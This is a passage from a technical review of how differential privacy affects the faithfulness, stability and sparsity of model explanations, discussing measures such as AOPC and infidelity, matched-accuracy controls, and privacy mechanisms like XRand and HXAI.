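| TEM | 0.34, 0.59, 0.74 | 0.18, 0.21, 0.31 | 0.24, 0.23, 0.41 |
| DP-Prompt | 0.69, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.39, 0.37, 0.37 | 0.40, 0.37, 0.36 |
| DP-BART | 0.30, 0.60, 0.64 | 0.16, 0.27, 0.34 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.41 |

On SST-2 and Trustpilot, every kind of rewriting made the explanations less faithful on average. A larger ε usually helped with TEM and DP-BART but hardly changed the results for DP-Prompt.

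Dhaini and colleagues conclude that privacy sometimes improves explainability, since some composite scores were higher with rewriting than without. On Trustpilot, the scores rose because the predictions improved. With DP-BART at ε = 1,500, F rose from 0.73 to 0.95 while E fell from 0.46 to 0.41. On AG News, E did rise, but the baseline looks unreliable. At α = ¼, the composite scores of the five models trained without rewriting had a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with at most 0.02 for those trained with DP-Prompt, which suggests that at least one of the non-private models failed to train properly.

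Failed training may also explain the effect of model size. The larger versions of two models scored 0.12 to 0.29 lower than the smaller ones, and the researchers recommend small models for private text. But the larger models were much worse at the task itself, with an F of 0.45 against 0.78 on SST-2, and the paper doesn't compare the sizes on the original texts alone.

The task also seems to matter. The researchers suggest that news articles contain several words that point to the same topic, so some remain after rewriting, whereas a short review can lose its only decisive word.

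LIME and SHAP usually had the highest scores, and the researchers describe them as more robust to rewriting than the gradient methods. But they also scored highest without rewriting, so their scores could fall further. On SST-2 with the strictest TEM setting, the composite at α = ¼ fell from 0.57 to 0.24 for LIME and from 0.41 to 0.22 for Integrated Gradients. In the image and time-series results of Saifullah and colleagues, by contrast, occlusion and KernelSHAP lost less smoothness than most gradient methods.

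#### Why not compare the words directly?

Top-k overlap and rank correlation need two lists of scores for the same features, so neither applies when a program rewrites "The film was a dull mess" as "A boring movie". The first text has six words, the second has three, and they share only "a". TEM keeps one word per position, which makes the lists the same length, but if it replaces "dull" with "grey", the fifth score describes a different word in each list. Matching words by meaning would require another model, whose errors would count as changes in the explanation.

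Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid the problem because they test each attribution against its own model and text, but they can't show whether the private model relies on the same evidence as the original one. A researcher could test that by giving both models the same original text, so that only the model differs, and comparing their attributions.

The changed words are themselves a problem for the person who wrote the text, because an explanation that highlights "grey" is of little use to someone who wrote "dull".

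#### Private training and attention

Private training can change which words a language model relies on, even though it doesn't alter the text. Attention gives each token a weight proportional to the exponential of a relevance score. If noise with standard deviation s is added to that score, the expected exponential grows by a factor of exp(s²/2), which is 1.6 for s = 1 and 7.4 for s = 2. Even noise that averages zero therefore inflates the weight of the tokens it affects most. *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer* (2024) derives an effect of this kind and calls it attention distraction, because it draws attention away from more relevant tokens.

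Sardar, Islam and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in models trained on tables. In *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model*, they turned census and hospital records into text such as "age: 35 occupation: Sales" and trained two language models on it, both without privacy and at nine values of ε from 1 to 50. Private training moved attention from features the researchers had classed as critical to the task towards others, such as administrative and demographic details. Integrated Gradients showed the same shift, so the models themselves probably changed. If so, a faithful attribution should give more weight to those details, even though the explanation looks worse to a reader who knows the subject.

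### What is known about sparsity?

Researchers have hardly measured how DP affects the sparsity of attributions. Saifullah and colleagues, Bonsignori and colleagues, and Dhaini and colleagues all computed attributions with and without privacy, but none reported the Gini index or entropy. Chalasani and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for adversarial training, and the three DP studies already had the scores needed to make it. The closest substitutes are the impurity scores of Oliveira and colleagues, which may have become less concentrated at ε = 0.01, and the length of the rule lists from random forests, which depended on the number of trees and features.

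There is more evidence on the sparsity of counterfactual explanations, meaning the number of features that have to change to alter the prediction. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with DP-SGD at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 10 on two datasets, one with 14 features from brain recordings and one with 529 Wi-Fi signals for identifying a building. They report that privacy affected sparsity only mildly, with the largest effect at ε = 1 and on the Wi-Fi data. The average distance between an input and its counterfactual also stayed stable on the brain recordings, at 5.78 to 6.22.

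The models' accuracy changed much more, falling at ε = 1 from 96% to 82% on the brain recordings and from 100% to 40% on the Wi-Fi data. Explanations can stay sparse despite such a loss because sparsity depends heavily on the explainer. The study used *NICE* (2021), which builds a counterfactual from the nearest suitable record in the data, and for the Wi-Fi data the researchers set it to favour small and sparse changes. NICE can find a small change that alters the prediction even when most predictions are wrong.

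A useful counterfactual must also be able to change the model's decision. In *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues trained a neural network to generate counterfactuals, adding increasing amounts of noise during training. They measured prediction gain, or how much the suggested change raises the probability of the desired class. On housing data, the gain fell from 0.488 without noise to 0.055 at the highest noise level. A counterfactual with a gain that small will rarely reverse a decision, however few features it changes. Noise in the model being explained also lowered the gain, but on the housing data the lightest of the three noise levels lowered it less than the other two.

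Equally sparse counterfactuals can also recommend different changes. Oksuz and colleagues cite a warning that private training may move a model's decision boundary and make its counterfactuals harder to act on. In the earlier example with a risk score of 10 and a cut-off of 5, changing x₁ to 0 reverses the refusal. If private training changed the model to 3x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃, the score would still be 10 and the sparsest counterfactual would still change one feature, but that feature would be x₂. An applicant who changed x₁ to 0, following the first model's counterfactual, would score 7 under the second model and be refused again.

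## Is the change caused by privacy, by lost accuracy or by the measure?

The explanations of private and non-private models can score differently for three reasons. Clipping and noise may change what the model relies on. Private training may make the model less accurate, and any equally inaccurate model might have similar explanations. Or the measure may be affected by something else that differs between the models, such as their confidence. Most experiments so far can't separate these causes, because they compare a private model with a more accurate non-private one.

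*Auditing Explanation Faithfulness in Privacy-Preserving Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) is an exception. The researchers trained network-attack detectors on two traffic datasets, ToN_IoT and CICIDS2017. Each client in the federation used DP-SGD. The models were a plain neural network, at ε = 8, 4 and 1, and a small transformer, at ε = 4 and 1. The explainers were Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers.

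Private training raised both measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and the AOPC gap, although the researchers had expected explanations to become less faithful, as studies of images and text had reported. The AOPC gap is the average drop in output when the most relevant features are removed first, minus the average drop when the least relevant are removed first. The increase appeared with every seed but was smaller at the strongest privacy setting.

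The detectors themselves got worse, especially at finding man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder secretly relays traffic between two machines. The F1 score for these attacks, which are rare in the data, fell from 0.65 to 0.05. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so at 0.05 the detector either misses at least 95% of these attacks or is wrong in at least 95% of its alarms for them. Its explanations can still be faithful if they correctly describe why the model missed an attack. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) argues for testing such systems class by class, since separate tests of privacy and robustness can miss such failures.

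### The matched-accuracy control

To separate privacy from lost accuracy, a researcher needs non-private models that are as weak as the private one. The comparison works as follows:

1. Train the private model and measure its accuracy.
2. Weaken non-private models until they have the same accuracy, for example by stopping training early, using a smaller network or corrupting some of the training labels.
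3. Explain the same inputs with every model.
4. Split the total change in the score into two parts:

private − ordinary = (weakened − ordinary) + (private − weakened).

The change from the ordinary model to the weakened one is the effect of lost accuracy, and the change from the weakened model to the private one is what privacy adds. Suppose the AOPC gap is 0.40 for the ordinary model, 0.53 for the weakened one and 0.55 for the private one. Lost accuracy then accounts for 0.13 of the 0.15 increase, and privacy accounts for the other 0.02.

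Following a preregistered plan, the researchers weakened the audit's non-private models in three separate ways. The weakened models largely reproduced the increase in faithfulness. In centralised training, a small part of the increase was not reproduced, and the researchers attribute it to clipping. Clipping could plausibly have this effect because it reduces the influence of rare examples and may leave the model relying more on common patterns.

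Each of the three methods has its own side effects. For example, a smaller network may use fewer features, and one trained on corrupted labels may be less confident. If all three methods produce the same change, the side effects of any one method are unlikely to be the cause.

Models with equal accuracy can still make different errors. If man-in-the-middle attacks make up 1% of the traffic, a model that misses all of them loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. A weakened model could lose the same amount through scattered errors on common traffic and still detect the rare attacks. The control is more convincing if the models also match in accuracy on each class.

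The control shows that other ways of weakening the model would have changed the explanations in much the same way. This doesn't make privacy harmless, because private training caused the loss of accuracy, and anyone who uses the private model gets both the lower accuracy and the changed explanations.

Prediction errors may not be the direct cause either. In the audit, the AOPC gap widened even for well-represented classes whose F1 scores remained stable. Weakening a model may therefore change how it uses its features even when its predictions stay correct.

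### Why might a weaker model score higher?

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that deletion scores depend on how many features a model uses. The first two rows of the table are the paper's examples, with the weights sorted by size, and the other two extend the pattern. Each model is linear, outputs 1 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1), and has an exact attribution. The averages cover the four removals.

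| Weights | Drop, most relevant first | Drop, least relevant first | AOPC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0), constant output of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AOPC gap triples between the first and third models, although every attribution is perfectly faithful. If weakening a detector makes it rely on fewer features, its AOPC gap can rise without any improvement in its explanations. This may be what happened in the audit.

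The last row shows that the gap falls to 0 once a model stops using its input, so the effect has a limit. That would fit the smaller increase at ε = 1. It would also fit another result of the audit, in which plain federated averaging collapsed when malicious clients sent corrupted updates. The model's utility score fell from 0.83 to 0.20 and the AOPC gap from 0.58 to 0.21. So the gap's rise under private training doesn't mean that the measure always gives weak models higher scores.

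Three more robust ways of combining updates preserved both scores under attack: the median, multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging. Without an attack, the median and Krum reduced faithfulness somewhat. The researchers judged the trimmed mean to be the best compromise.

Interactions between features affect deletion scores too. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs either feature of a pair with one that needs both:

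f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄).

The AOPC for f₃ is at most 0.6 in any order of removal, because removing one feature of a pair changes nothing, while the AOPC for f₄ is always at least 0.65. The worst ranking for f₄ therefore scores higher than the best ranking for f₃.

Their solution is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce for that model and input:

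normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The first three models in the table then all score 1 when the most relevant features go first and 0 when the least relevant go first. The constant model's lowest and highest values are equal, so its score is undefined.

Edin and colleagues found that the limits differed widely across twelve language models. On the same short reviews, the maximum AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be near the maximum for the first but mediocre for the second. Normalising hardly changed the ranking of explainers within a model (Kendall correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 between the rankings before and after), but it often changed the ranking of models much more, with correlations as low as 0.25. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even when two models differ only in their training seed.

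Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the features, and 10 features have about 3.6 million possible orders. The paper's approximation keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step and needs about B × N² runs of the model for N features. With B = 5 and 80 features, that is 32,000 runs per input. B = 5 was enough for most of the paper's datasets, but news articles needed B = 1,000.

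Two other studies support the warning. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) found large differences in deletion scores between otherwise comparable text classifiers, and showed that masked texts fall outside what the models saw in training. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested passages that people had marked as evidence. On five of six datasets, the same passages were less sufficient for the most accurate model than for simpler ones, so the difference came from the models.

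### Starting confidence

Deletion scores also depend on a model's starting confidence, f(x), because confidence can't drop by more than that. The simplest correction divides each drop by f(x). In the audit, the increase in faithfulness remained after a correction for this limit. If the private detectors were less confident than the others, the limit would have hidden part of the increase rather than caused it.

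Dividing by f(x) isn't always enough, because confidence rarely falls to 0. In the earlier example, two ten-class models started at confidences of 0.95 and 0.5, and both ended at 0.1. Dividing by the starting confidence gives drops of 0.89 and 0.80, which still differ. Carton and colleagues divide by the null difference instead, which is the drop when every feature is missing:

null difference = f(x) − f(empty input).

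With this correction, both models score 1. The null difference also accounts for a model's tendency to favour one class. On a fact-checking dataset, the correction removed most of an apparent difference in comprehensiveness between claims the evidence supported and claims it refuted.

Neither correction removes the effect of using fewer features. The first three models in the table all start at a confidence of 1 and end at 0, so the corrections leave their AOPC gaps at 0.25, 0.55 and 0.75. An increase that remains after correcting for starting confidence may therefore still come from the measure.

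### Scale and units

Suppose one model's output is c times another's for every input, and its attributions are also c times as large. Both terms inside the infidelity formula grow by a factor of c, and the formula squares their difference:

E[(I·cφ − (c f(x) − c f(x − I)))²] = c² × INFD(φ).

Max-sensitivity measures the length of a change in the attribution, so it grows by a factor of c. Rank correlations, top-k overlap, the Gini index and entropy don't change.

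In the running example, halving the model and the noisy list (5, 1, 3, −2) reduces the infidelity from 3.25 to 0.81. Halving the model and its Integrated Gradients scores reduces the max-sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.3. Yet every relative error stays the same. Classifiers can differ in scale like this if the explainer uses raw class scores, since multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which class has the highest score.

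Dividing infidelity by the mean squared change in output removes the effect of scale. The noisy list then scores 3.25/11.5 ≈ 0.28 for both versions of the model, and a blank explanation scores 1. The evaluator can likewise divide max-sensitivity by the length of the original attribution vector. *Metrics*, part of the documentation for the explanation library Captum, describes this as standard behaviour.

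Captum also has an option, off by default, that rescales the attributions to fit the output changes as well as possible before computing infidelity. This removes the effect of the attributions' scale but not that of the model's output, so multiplying the output by c still multiplies infidelity by c². The option also gives the doubled list (12, 6, 2, 0) a perfect infidelity of 0, which would hide an error that matters to anyone who reads the individual scores.

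Standardising attributions separately causes a worse problem. Infidelity compares a predicted change in output with the actual change, so both must have the same units. Saifullah and colleagues report rescaling attribution maps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for their evaluation measures, and they mention no exception for infidelity. If they rescaled the maps for infidelity too, the predicted changes were no longer in the units of the model's output.

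The same standardisation turns the exact attribution (6, 3, 1, 0) into (1.53, 0.22, −0.65, −1.09) and raises its infidelity for single removals from 0 to 7.9. If the model's output and attribution were ten times smaller, the standardised attribution would be the same, but its infidelity would be 0.66. Both original attributions are exact, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the output. Infidelity ranks computed this way therefore can't show whether private training made explanations less faithful.

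Their AOPC results don't have this problem, because standardising a map preserves the order of its scores. Like the audit, they used the gap between the two orders of removal. Their evidence that private training reduces faithfulness therefore comes mainly from AOPC, which still depends on how confident each model is and how it uses features.

### Models with little to explain

Depending on the measure, the explanations of a useless model can look perfect, look worthless or be impossible to score. When a model ignores its input, the correct attribution is 0 for every feature. This attribution has an infidelity and a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible values, but its comprehensiveness is also 0. Its Gini index and faithfulness correlation are undefined because both require dividing by zero.

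Some of the private models in the image and time-series study may have predicted the same class for nearly every input. On Wafer, a dataset of sensor readings from chip manufacturing, all four models with private training had the same accuracy, 89.21%, despite using two architectures and two training methods. A federated model without privacy noise also had this accuracy. About 11% of the wafers are abnormal, so a model that labels every wafer normal would be about 89% accurate.

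Such a model's confidence may still vary slightly, and an explainer will detect that variation. Standardising the scores to a standard deviation of 1 then magnifies it. If their standard deviation was 0.001, they become 1,000 times larger, so an almost blank map can look busy.

An unchanged faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that explanation quality was preserved, because there may have been no faithfulness to lose. This concern applies to the private models of Allana and colleagues, which were no more accurate than a constant prediction.

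If the null difference is small, meaning that removing every feature barely changes the output, no ranking of features can be informative about that prediction. This can happen for one class and not for another. Carton and colleagues studied a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so an explanation with no words is already sufficient for that class. An intrusion detector that labels traffic as normal by default would have the same problem.

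A researcher can leave out inputs with a null difference near 0, but has to report how many there were. If private training leaves 60% of inputs with a null difference near 0, averaging over the other 40% would make the model's explanations look much better than they are.

### What the audit leaves open about images

A network record has tens of features, each with its own meaning, while a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. In the earlier linear example, noise in the weights mostly cancelled in the prediction but remained visible in the heat map. In a table of traffic features, this noise has far fewer values to scatter across. The audit's results also cover only faithfulness, so they don't show whether the explanations stayed stable or sparse.

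In the image and time-series study, private training without federated learning produced models that were 1.7 to 32.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones. The smallest drop, from 98.7% to 97.0%, was for a network that detects anomalies in time series. Some of the heat maps for the privately trained version of this network still highlighted points far from the anomaly. This suggests that private training can scatter attributions without a large loss of accuracy, but the evidence is a few examples judged by eye, and the network's error rate more than doubled.

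At the other extreme, one document classifier's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 60.2%, so any fall in its explanation scores could be due to privacy, lost accuracy or both. The same is true of the brain-tumour study that CERN summarises, in which performance and heat maps worsened together. Deliberately weakening non-private image models would show whether poor training alone produces the same scattered or blank maps.

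### A fair test

A test that separates the three causes could run as follows:

1. Choose the measures before training and justify them by how people will use the explanations. Shanklin and colleagues proved that common faithfulness measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so a later choice could decide the result.
2. Train ordinary and private models with the same set of seeds. The differences among the ordinary models show how much retraining changes explanations without privacy, a baseline that Manna and Sett didn't report.
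3. Weaken further non-private models in at least two ways to match the private models' accuracy, overall and for each class. Train another set with clipping but no noise.
4. Explain the same inputs with the same explainer and baseline values, and check the null difference for each class.
5. Measure faithfulness, stability and sparsity on all of these models, using normalised AOPC, infidelity divided by the mean squared output change, max-sensitivity divided by the attribution's length, and the Gini index.
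6. Average the results into one value per trained model before testing for differences, because thousands of images explained with one model are still only one training run.

With ten seeds, three values of ε and two ways of weakening the models, this experiment requires 110 models for each dataset and architecture: 10 ordinary, 30 private, 60 weakened and 10 clipping-only. Training that many is practical for small tabular networks but takes a lot of compute for large image models. Public data suits this experiment because the non-private models would give private records no formal protection.

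The results should include the size of each difference in the measure's own units as well as ranks. The audit reports large effects by Cliff's δ, which is the share of pairs in which the private score is higher minus the share in which it is lower. δ reaches its maximum of 1 when every private score exceeds every non-private one, even if only by 0.001. With five seeds, and so five pairs of models, the usual two-sided signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, however large the differences are.

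| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Private and ordinary models differ no more than two ordinary models do | Variation between training runs |
| The difference disappears once the scores are normalised | The measure |
| Weakened models match the private ones, and both differ from ordinary models | Lost accuracy |
| Private models differ from weakened ones, and clipping alone reproduces the difference | Clipping |
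| Private models differ from weakened ones, and clipping alone doesn't reproduce the difference | Noise, or noise combined with clipping |

Measuring all three properties on the same models would also help explain the audit's surprising result. If the private detectors scored higher because they relied on fewer features, their Gini index should have risen along with the AOPC gap, and normalising the AOPC should remove most of the increase.

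## Which choices keep explanations usable?

Organisations have to choose a privacy mechanism before researchers have run such tests. The choice depends first on whose data needs protection. One reference record among a million barely changes an explanation, so a little noise can hide it, but hiding the query takes much more noise because the query determines the whole explanation.

### Fitting an explanation privately

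For a query z and m private reference records x, the explainer that Patel and colleagues designed looks for the scores φ that minimise

L(φ) = (1/m) Σ α(‖x − z‖) × (φ·(x − z) − f(x))²,

where the weight α falls as a record's distance from z grows. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any list of scores φ whose length is at most 1.
2. Compute the gradient of L over the reference records and add Gaussian noise.
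3. Move φ a small step against the noisy gradient. If its length now exceeds 1, shrink it back to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a fixed number of times, and release the final φ.

One record's effect on the gradient stays within 1/m if its weight at distance r is at most 1/(2r(r + 1)). The guarantee covers only the reference records, because the formula uses the query without noise.

The table shows the excess loss, meaning how much worse the private explanation fits than the best possible one.

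| Reference data | Records | Excess loss at ε = 0.01 | Excess loss at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 12,156 | 0.014 | 0.0022 |
| Film reviews | 8.8 million | 0.0027 | 0.00043 |
| Census | 1.5 million | 0.0057 | 0.00026 |

These values are hard to judge without knowing the loss of a blank explanation. Word overlap is easier to interpret. For film reviews at ε = 0.1, the private explainer shared on average 3.9 of its five most influential words with LIME and 2.6 with MIM, another non-private explainer. Heat maps of faces looked meaningful only above ε ≈ 0.07, probably because that dataset has many pixels and few records.

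Even without privacy noise, the loss function can make an explanation unfaithful. The linear model in the loss has no constant term, so it always predicts 0 at the query. Suppose the model being explained outputs 1 for every input. The correct attribution is 0 for every feature, but if most reference records have a lower income than the person in the query, the best-fitting φ gives income a nonzero score.

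#### Spending less on each new explanation

At ε = 0.01 each, 1,500 explanations have a total ε of 15 under basic composition and about 2.35 under advanced composition. Patel and colleagues reduce the total by using earlier explanations in three ways:

- The system reuses the explanation of a nearby query at no cost, but never copies a copy, because the errors could accumulate.
- Otherwise, it starts the gradient descent from an earlier explanation that already fits the new query well, which takes fewer steps. It picks this starting point at random, strongly favouring good fits, and the choice uses about as much budget as one step.
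- When the budget runs out, it treats the past queries as a new reference dataset, labelled by their own private explanations. Further explanations then cost nothing but fit less well.

The test used 4,500 queries each for the census and film-review data, with at most 300 steps per explanation. The average fell to 121 steps for the census and 149 for the reviews. A more aggressive version needed only 43 and 28, with a similar spread of losses. The total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so 43 steps use about 38% of the privacy budget that 300 would, and 28 steps use about 31%.

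The first 100 or so queries used most of the privacy budget. Queries from sparse parts of the data used more than queries from dense parts, so people with unusual records use up more of a shared budget. Overfitting also increased budget use. With an overfitted model, 87 of 500 queries needed a full computation, compared with 58 for a better-fitted model.

The same paper used the explainer on privately trained models. On film reviews, these models were 52% accurate at ε = 0.5, 74% at ε = 2 and 81% at ε = 10. The explanations fitted the ε = 0.5 model worst, and generally fitted worse around inputs that a model often misclassified. A model with 52% accuracy on a two-way task is close to guessing, so we can't tell whether the worse fit came from the privacy mechanism itself or from the lost accuracy.

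A later method, FastSHAP++, trains a private explainer once. Its subsequent explanations are post-processing, so they use no more privacy budget. A system can also avoid using budget for each explanation by relying on public reference records or a fixed baseline, if these make a sensible point of comparison.

### Hiding which features matter most

Some mechanisms protect the model rather than a person. *XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) considers a cloud service that detects malware and returns a SHAP explanation with each result. An attacker can add up many explanations to find the features that most strongly suggest a harmless program. The attacker then submits harmless programs with a particular combination of those features, and the service trains on them. The retrained detector associates that combination with harmless programs, so it misses malware that contains it.

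XRand hides the top k features in this overall ranking:

1. The service adds up the SHAP scores for its own data and ranks the features by their totals.
2. Each top-k feature keeps its place with probability e^β / (e^β + τ − 1). Otherwise it trades places with one of the next τ features, and trades that do less damage to the explanations are more likely.
3. For each query, the service computes the ordinary SHAP list. It then looks for a small change that produces the new order and still approximates the model near the input.

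The random trades happen only once, so an attacker can't average them out by asking again.

With k = 1, XRand might swap x₁ and x₂ in the running example. A tie satisfies the new order, so the closest list to (6, 3, 1, 0) is (4.5, 4.5, 1, 0). Its infidelity for single removals is only 1.1, whereas local-DP noise at ε = 1 added about 800. XRand's infidelity is so much lower because it hides much less information. For example, the score of x₃ is still exact and reveals that person's value of x₃. Oksuz and colleagues note that researchers have evaluated XRand only against this kind of backdoor attack, and not against attacks that reconstruct inputs or identify training records.

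#### Does XRand keep explanations faithful?

Nguyen and colleagues prove a local-DP guarantee in which the total ε is the sum of the budgets for the k features. A feature can only swap places within the top k + τ, so the guarantee can hold only between rankings whose top k + τ contain the same features. The next table applies their formula to k = 10 and τ = 50, assuming that every swap does equal damage.

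| Total ε | Chance that a top-ten feature keeps its place |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 100 | 99.8% |

The defence worked well at small budgets. When the attacker supplied 1% of the training samples, the attack's success rate against a tree-based detector fell from 77.8% to 10.2% at ε = 1. Its success rate against a neural network fell to 5.3% at ε = 10.

To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the most important 20% of features and measured the change in the log-odds of the prediction. Across 20,000 programs, the XRand explanations did about as well as the original SHAP explanations at both ε = 1 and ε = 10. Yet according to the formula, nearly all of the top ten features are displaced at those privacy budgets.

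The test is probably too broad to detect the trades. The detector has 2,351 features, so 20% is about 470, while XRand reorders only the top 60 of the overall ranking. Removing 470 features will usually remove both features in a traded pair. Likewise, in the running example, removing the top two features lowers the output by 9 with or without the trade. Removing only the top ten features would be a better test.

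In one plotted program, fewer than ten scores changed visibly. Most of an explanation therefore stays intact, but the top of the overall ranking, which an auditor is likely to read first, is wrong by design.

Later defences tend to add noise to the scores themselves, as Gul and Homayounvala do in DP-FedSHAP.

### Releasing only group summaries

Another option is to leave individual explanations free of noise and not release them. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *HXAI*, apply this to electricity grids, where an operator wants to know which appliances cause peaks in demand. Their system works as follows:

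1. A secure device in each home trains a model of that household's demand and computes SHAP scores for its appliances.
2. The household sees its own scores without noise.
3. The device adds up each appliance's scores over time, adds Laplace noise and sends the totals to a server.
4. The server adds up the noisy totals from all the households in a zone.
5. The device keeps track of the ε used so far and refuses further queries once it reaches the household's limit.

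The zone totals are more reliable than any one household's because the noise from different households partly cancels.

Adding noise directly to SHAP scores at ε ≈ 1.05 changed their signs and order, and made some unimportant features look important. At the same ε, the zone summaries kept the main features near the top with the right signs, although their scores shrank. The evidence is bar charts of two datasets, not a count of sign changes or a rank correlation at that ε.

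The next table gives the best results for any ε from 0.1 to 20. The alternative, central noise, adds noise to the combined explanation instead of to each household's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional.

| Dataset | HXAI: cosine similarity | HXAI: rank correlation | Central noise: cosine similarity | Central noise: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | 0.9999 | 0.9991 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
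| Bike rentals | 0.9999 | 0.9854 | – | – |
| Household power | 0.9908 | 0.4162 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

For household power, the ranking was poor even though the cosine similarity was above 0.99. This can happen when one feature dominates. The lists (10, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) have a cosine similarity of 0.9996 but a rank correlation of only 0.2. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that HXAI preserves the order of features, but the household power results support this only for the few largest features.

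The poor results for central noise are suspicious. A trusted server that adds noise once needs less of it than many households that each add their own, so central noise should have performed better at the same level of protection. The two methods may have scaled their noise differently or protected different things.

The best result on household power also came from a version that gives important features a larger share of ε. Identifying those features requires using the private scores, so the selection can itself reveal information and needs part of the privacy budget.

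HXAI's guarantee covers only a single time step of a household's history. In a simulation of HXAI with 50 households over 100 time steps, one household started at ε = 0.16, which made its explanation too noisy to be useful, and settled on 6.73. Over all 100 steps, that adds up to ε = 673, so daily routines have almost no formal protection. Each home's model also learns from the same readings. If one reading changes the model, it can change the SHAP scores at every time step, and the noise has to cover that too.

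#### What happens to the individual explanation?

The operator can't find out why the forecast for one home was high, and an outside auditor can't check that home's explanation. The household can still read the explanation because it has both the data and the model. A loan applicant usually doesn't have the lender's model, so the lender would have to compute the explanation and send it.

Sending an exact explanation to the applicant exposes their data only if somebody else obtains the report, through a security breach or because the applicant shares it. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating such reports as sensitive data by encrypting them, restricting access and limiting how long an organisation keeps them. These controls provide no ε guarantee, but they leave the explanation intact. They don't protect the training records from an applicant who submits many queries, so the model needs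 private training as well.

### Processing after the noise

If an individual explanation must go to someone who is not allowed to learn the input, the system has to add noise. It can then clean up the noisy list, and this is post-processing if the cleanup rule uses only that list and public information. The table applies four cleanup rules to the noisy list from the running example. The original list, (6, 3, 1, 0), has a Gini index of 0.50 and an infidelity of 0.

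| Rule | Result | Gini index | Infidelity, single removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1, 3, −2) | 0.30 | 3.25 |
| Set scores smaller than 2.5 in size to zero | (5, 0, 3, 0) | 0.56 | 3.50 |
| Set negative scores to zero | (5, 1, 3, 0) | 0.47 | 2.25 |
| Shift all scores equally so that they add up to 10 | (5.75, 1.75, 3.75, −1.25) | 0.31 | 2.69 |
| Average x₁ with x₂, and x₃ with x₄ | (3, 3, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.36 | 2.38 |

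Zeroing small scores improves the Gini index and makes the list look even sparser than the original. But it makes the explanation worse, because it deletes x₂, the second most important feature, and keeps x₃.

Setting negative scores to zero makes the list sparser and more faithful here. This is safe only if the public already knows that no feature can lower the output. Shifting the scores relies on completeness, and it counts as post-processing only if the system has already released the prediction of 10. With d features, the shift removes 1/d of the noise variance, which is 25% for four features and 2.5% for 40.

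Averaging over groups of two halves the noise variance but hides real differences within each group. With Laplace noise of scale b, the expected infidelity is 1.25 + b² with averaging and 2b² without it, so averaging helps once b exceeds about 1.1. At b = 2.4, averaging reduces the expected infidelity from 11.5 to about 7.

Summing the scores in each group works better before adding noise than after. Grouping does not increase the clipped total, so the same noise scale gives the same guarantee, but each group receives one draw of noise instead of one per feature. For a block of 196 pixels, this makes the noise in the block's total 14 times smaller.

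#### Sparse output from a random explanation

Sparsity can look acceptable even when an explanation contains almost no information. *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* (2022) studies explanations that mark each feature as important or unimportant, and protects them with randomised response, which flips some marks at random. At ε = 0.0001 per feature, or 0.14 for the whole explanation, the graph extraction attack performed close to random guessing, and the paper judges the change in sparsity acceptable. But standard randomised response at that ε keeps each mark with a probability of only 50.0025%, so about half of the roughly 1,400 features end up marked as important, almost regardless of the original explanation.

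The order of the steps also affects sparsity. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) clip the scores, set small ones to zero and then add Gaussian noise, so the released list is no longer sparse. They search for settings that make it hard to tell whether an image was in the training data while keeping the explanation useful. For explainers with their own settings, such as the number of samples in LIME, they tune those instead. Across 15 explainers, this reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average. The method has no DP guarantee.

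Usefulness here means only low max-sensitivity, so the 3.3% isn't evidence of faithfulness. Ben Hmida and colleagues rejected the infidelity metric because it was 10–100 for some explainers and 1,000–40,000 for others, but differences in the scale of the scores could cause this. Clipping and zeroing alone reduced usefulness, and adding noise fixed the problem, which is surprising because fresh noise should raise max-sensitivity.

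Without a DP guarantee, sparsity can be a privacy risk. *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) describes an attack on home-energy models that searches for low-entropy SHAP explanations, in which a few features account for most of the attribution. The attack is based on the assumption that a model's explanations are more concentrated for records it has memorised. If the kettle repeatedly dominates a household's explanations on winter evenings, an attacker may conclude that the household was in the training data.

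### Choices made in training

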